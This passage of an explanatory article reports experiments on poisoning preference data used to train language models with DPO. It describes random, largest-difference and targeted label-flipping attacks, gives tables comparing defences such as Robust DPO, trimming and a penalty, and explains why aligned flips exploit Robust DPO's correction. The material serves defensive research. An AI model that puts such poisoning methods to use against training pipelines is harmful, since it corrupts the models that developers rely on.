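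Yang and colleagues used the same fact to build defences and compared them with noise-robust losses on 160,000 pairs from Reddit. They flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. One attack flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest feature differences, and another, targeted attack chose flips that push the model in the opposite direction from clean training. Their trimming defence removes the pairs with the largest feature differences, whatever their labels, much as RoLR discards long inputs. The "penalty" discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

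The table gives each model's distance from a model trained with DPO on clean labels. The distance measures how differently the two models distribute probability over 100 candidate answers, and is zero when they distribute it identically.

| Method | No flips | Random | Largest differences | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
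| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Under random flips, Robust DPO was a quarter as far from the clean model as DPO was, but under the targeted attack it was nearly four times as far. Both results follow from the correction in its formula, which at a 30% flip rate adds a pull of 0.75 towards every recorded label. When flips are random, the pulls from wrong labels cancel part of the pull from correct ones, and the remainder restores the strength lost to noise. But if an attacker has aligned the flips, the pulls add up in the attacker's direction.

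Dr. DPO did worse than DPO even under random flips, although Im and Li recommend it for noisy data whose two classes are poorly separated. Trimming worked very well against the attack that flipped the pairs with the largest differences, because it removed exactly those pairs. The targeted attack spread its flips more widely, and trimming removed only 42% of them.

The penalty appears to protect best against targeted flips, largely because it prevents the model from learning. In the space of model weights, the attack's target was 40.3 units from the clean solution, and training started halfway between them, about 20.2 units from each. Trimming with a penalty finished 21.2 units from the clean solution, so by this measure a developer who discarded all the preference data and kept the starting model would have ended up slightly closer.

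Smaller attacks make the defences harder to justify. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. On HH-RLHF, with a simpler distance based on two answers per prompt, the results were:

| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trimming with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 10% | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
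| 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.071 |

With 5% or 10% of labels flipped, models trained with the defences ended up further from the clean model than the model trained without them. The defences helped at 20% and 30%, but trimming added almost no benefit beyond that of the penalty. These experiments used linear scores on fixed text features and no triggers, so they don't show how a full language model would respond to the kind of attack that Fu and colleagues tested.
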